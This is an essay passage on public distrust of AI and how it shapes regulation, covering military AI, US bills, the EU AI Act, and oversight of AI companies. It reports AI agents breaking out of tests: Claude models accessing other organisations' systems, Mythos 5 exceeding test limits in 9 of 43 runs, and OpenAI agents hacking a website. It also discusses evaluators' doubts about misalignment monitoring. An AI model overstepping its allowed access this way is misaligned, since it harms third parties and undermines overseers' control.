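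Public distrust probably had little to do with these commitments. Soviet and American leaders kept people in charge of launches long before modern AI, and few leaders would want to give up that power. Distrust matters most here among the officials who buy warning systems and the officers who use them.

### Pressure from rivals

Even people who dislike military AI may accept it if an enemy has it. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human input. Americans became more supportive of developing these weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, or that the weapons could protect American troops. Governments are likely to use both arguments for any new weapon, so public opposition may weaken when a government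 wants support.

Officers may also use systems they distrust. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who surveyed students at American war colleges, described a "trust paradox" in which officers supported using AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. The weapons in the surveys were hypothetical, so the results don't show what the officers would do under orders. But they fit the wider evidence that people's attitudes toward a system poorly predict how much they rely on it.

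Rivalry between states can make fear of automated weapons a reason to build them. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. Respondents found the threats more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry them out. A leader can call off an ordinary threat but may not be able to stop an automatic launch. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous. Their experiments show only how people react to an imagined threat, and the danger to their own country might deter real leaders from adopting these systems.

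In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an AI-based system that could launch a retaliatory strike. The title refers to a Soviet system that could order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Lowther and McGiffin worried less about machine error than about an enemy striking first because it expected no reply.

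### Support for rules, and how much voters care

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of American adults wanted government rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Transformer, an AI news outlet, ran a poll in 2026 and reported that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

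But voters can tell a pollster they support rules on AI and still care more about prices or wars, in which case a politician who ignores AI may lose few votes. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues use, AI ranked below several other problems. They cite research showing that when an issue ranks low, elites and institutions have more influence on policy than the public does. They also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Support for rules was already broad by then, so the shocking news seems to have made people more interested in rules they already supported.

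According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the policy debate in Washington also shifted after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before that, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. The shift had more to do with what the model could do than with how much the public trusted it.

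In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of several tests and reached real computer systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. President Trump also still opposed regulation, according to *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

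The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed since 2023, so the level of concern can't explain why Congress became so much more active in 2026. Public distrust may still have mattered, because politicians who respond to an alarming event need to know that voters will support them.

### Three bills, none of them law

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe what they share. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much a developer must show:

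| Proposal | Main requirement | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

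The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

None of the three is law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if the draft had become law in December 2026, they would not have taken effect until June 2028. The government would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports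 that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027.

Other authorities can act sooner. California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories in November 2026. The White House told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as close to what the administration already does. A president can reverse these federal arrangements more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

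Companies also influence these laws. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but he wasn't sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Voters who want "regulation" may not be able to tell which of two such bills would restrain developers more.

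### The European Union's risk categories

The EU's AI Act already regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, including hiring, lending, policing and critical infrastructure, if the provider meets requirements such as risk management and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is that people are told they are dealing with AI, and most of the rest face no special rules.

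The high-risk category covers many uses that people distrust, such as hiring. In the German survey on threats from AI, people found AI in hiring more threatening than AI in medicine. But the law doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover AI in nuclear command.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These rules, the part of the law most relevant to catastrophe, depend on a model's capability and reach rather than on how uneasy a use makes people. It is less clear whether they apply to tests inside a company. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption covers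 the tests in which agents hacked other systems.

The European Commission also saw distrust as a problem to solve, and had called lack of trust a main factor holding back the use of AI, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. Its draft law was meant both to reduce risk and to increase use. The draft treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and mostly left developers to judge what was acceptable.

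Laux and colleagues object that people's trust may then not match how trustworthy a system is. A certificate might reassure people about a system that later fails, or fail to reassure people who have good reason for suspicion, such as members of groups that have suffered discrimination. Their criticism concerns the 2021 draft and focuses on public services, but the problem is more general, because a government that sees distrust as an obstacle to economic growth can respond by reassuring the public instead of restraining developers.

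### What the public can't see inside AI companies

The public mostly knows AI through products, but companies also use their newest models internally to write code and run research, sometimes before release. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed the danger from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It judged that its own internal use was more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe from misalignment that it already knew of or that might appear only in certain situations.

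If that is right, refusing to use a chatbot does little about the main danger, because a model can be risky inside a company even if nobody buys it. People can still distrust the company, but customers can't see internal use, so they depend on others for evidence.

The 2026 incidents show how patchy that evidence is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. During the tests, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It then widened its search to about 481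 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it deliberately gave another Claude model, Mythos 5, internet access during tests of its cyber abilities. The model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests lacked some of the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

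OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had several incidents too. In one, its agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks without disclosing it. During those weeks, the hack could not have made anyone outside the company warier.

Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but they work under limits that the companies set. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the company's safeguards or training had worked. They called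 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. It has since given METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

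Better access didn't make all the evidence public. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors develop AI faster. That danger is real, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment.

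In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of the company's own early-warning thresholds. Someone who read only the first conclusion might relax, although the second suggests that the margin of safety was shrinking.

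### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei (2026) presented this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of several voluntary steps. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

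Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it was meant to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he had published in September, he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. He wanted to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

On this account, the technology's builders slowed it down because of what they had learned about it. Public distrust played no direct part, though it may have played an indirect one. Amodei also writes that some job candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices, that rival companies notice and copy those practices, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic was newly listed, and investors and lawmakers were watching it. Its public statements can't show how much each pressure mattered.

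In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, to improve safety after their agents misbehaved. The companies were reacting to evidence about their own systems, which is closer to calibrated trust than to a general dislike of algorithms.

The January delay probably does little to slow dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (its model's median). Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and other companies can keep training. Six weeks could still help engineers fix a security problem, but the delay gives lawmakers almost no extra time to prepare for dangerous AI.

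### The case for distrust as a brake

Supporters of a slower pace argue that it would give safety research and law time to catch up with the technology. Amodei makes this argument about safety research. Trippenbach and colleagues make the related argument that widespread worry creates demand for laws that would otherwise lose to industry lobbying. They cite civil rights and climate campaigns, where public pressure put an issue on the political agenda, but these examples don't show that AI would follow the same path.

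Distrust can also shift the burden of proof. If people trusted developers by default, a regulator would need to show that a model was dangerous before stopping it. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission first. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, goes further by calling for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, as well as strong public support. Public distrust could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that development was safe.

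Requiring developers to prove their systems are safe is reasonable when they know much more than anyone else, but the necessary proof doesn't exist yet. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that the public can't develop good safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' private judgment. She wants the evidence to be open to inspection. Until that happens, a strict demand for proof would work like a ban, while companies could meet a loose one with whatever evidence they chose to provide.

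Public distrust may also support regulators who want to act against a powerful company. Laux and colleagues mention two systems that stopped operating after wide criticism, a Dutch one that predicted welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to find vulnerable children. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, applies a similar suspicion to the whole industry. He welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial races but argues that a company leading the race shouldn't decide how fast it goes.

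The fourth Anthropic incident is a small piece of evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search and found it while preparing evidence for METR. It is unknown whether the company would have found it anyway, but the episode suggests that having to show records to outsiders can make a company search more carefully.

### The case that distrust falls in the wrong places

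Critics can point out that the Dutch and Danish systems, like the driverless cars that California barred from its freeways, were visible and affected identifiable people. A research model inside a company has no passengers or rejected applicants who might complain, so the public has little reason to react to it until something goes wrong. Laux and colleagues' worry about a gap between trust and trustworthiness is most serious here, because the hidden system may be more dangerous.

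Distrust could also block systems that protect people. Amodei argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use to attack. For example, an AI that finds flaws in a hospital's software lets engineers fix them before criminals use them, though the same skill could help the criminals. Even in nuclear command, a program that compared satellite reports with radar data might recognise a false alarm sooner than a duty officer. A government that banned AI from all of nuclear command would lose that check, but if it allowed the program, it would have to make sure that officers didn't simply obey it.

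Amodei also thinks that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His company profits from continued development, which is a reason to test his argument rather than dismiss it. The argument depends on how far a careful developer would fall behind by slowing down.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are racing to build a dangerous kind of model, and only the first to succeed matters. The careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it wins and the careless one has a 10% chance. The careful company is ahead, so it has a 70% chance of winning. The overall risk is then:

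0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

If distrust makes only the careful company pause and its chance of winning falls to 50%, the overall risk is at least 5%, even if the pause removes all risk from its own model. If its chance of winning falls only to 68%, the pause lowers the overall risk as long as it cuts the company's own risk from 2% to below about 1.8%. A rule that slowed both companies equally and halved the risk from each would reduce the overall risk to 2.2%.

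A short pause by a company with a large lead can therefore be worthwhile, while a long one may help a careless rival. Nobody knows the real numbers, and real companies are not simply careful or careless. But distrust among customers and job applicants has the most effect on companies that care about their reputation, whereas a law can also slow the others. A national law still wouldn't bind foreign developers, so Amodei wants coordination with China as well as limits on its access to advanced chips. In November, he praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

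Finally, people may stop worrying once someone has promised them oversight. The nuclear commitments, for example, mainly promise "human control", however little checking the human does. Outside evaluators could become a similar formality. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR itself disclosed the social ties. It has also published criticism of Anthropic, so its work provides some useful information. But it can't stop a model's training or release, and only a regulator with legal power could do that against a company's wishes.

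Researchers could test some of these claims. If companies and regulators recorded why they delayed each model, outsiders could check whether public concern, an incident or a failed safety test came first. Researchers could also poll people before and after a company announces an outside evaluator, to see whether support for binding laws falls. If it does, voluntary oversight could weaken the pressure for laws that would apply to every developer.
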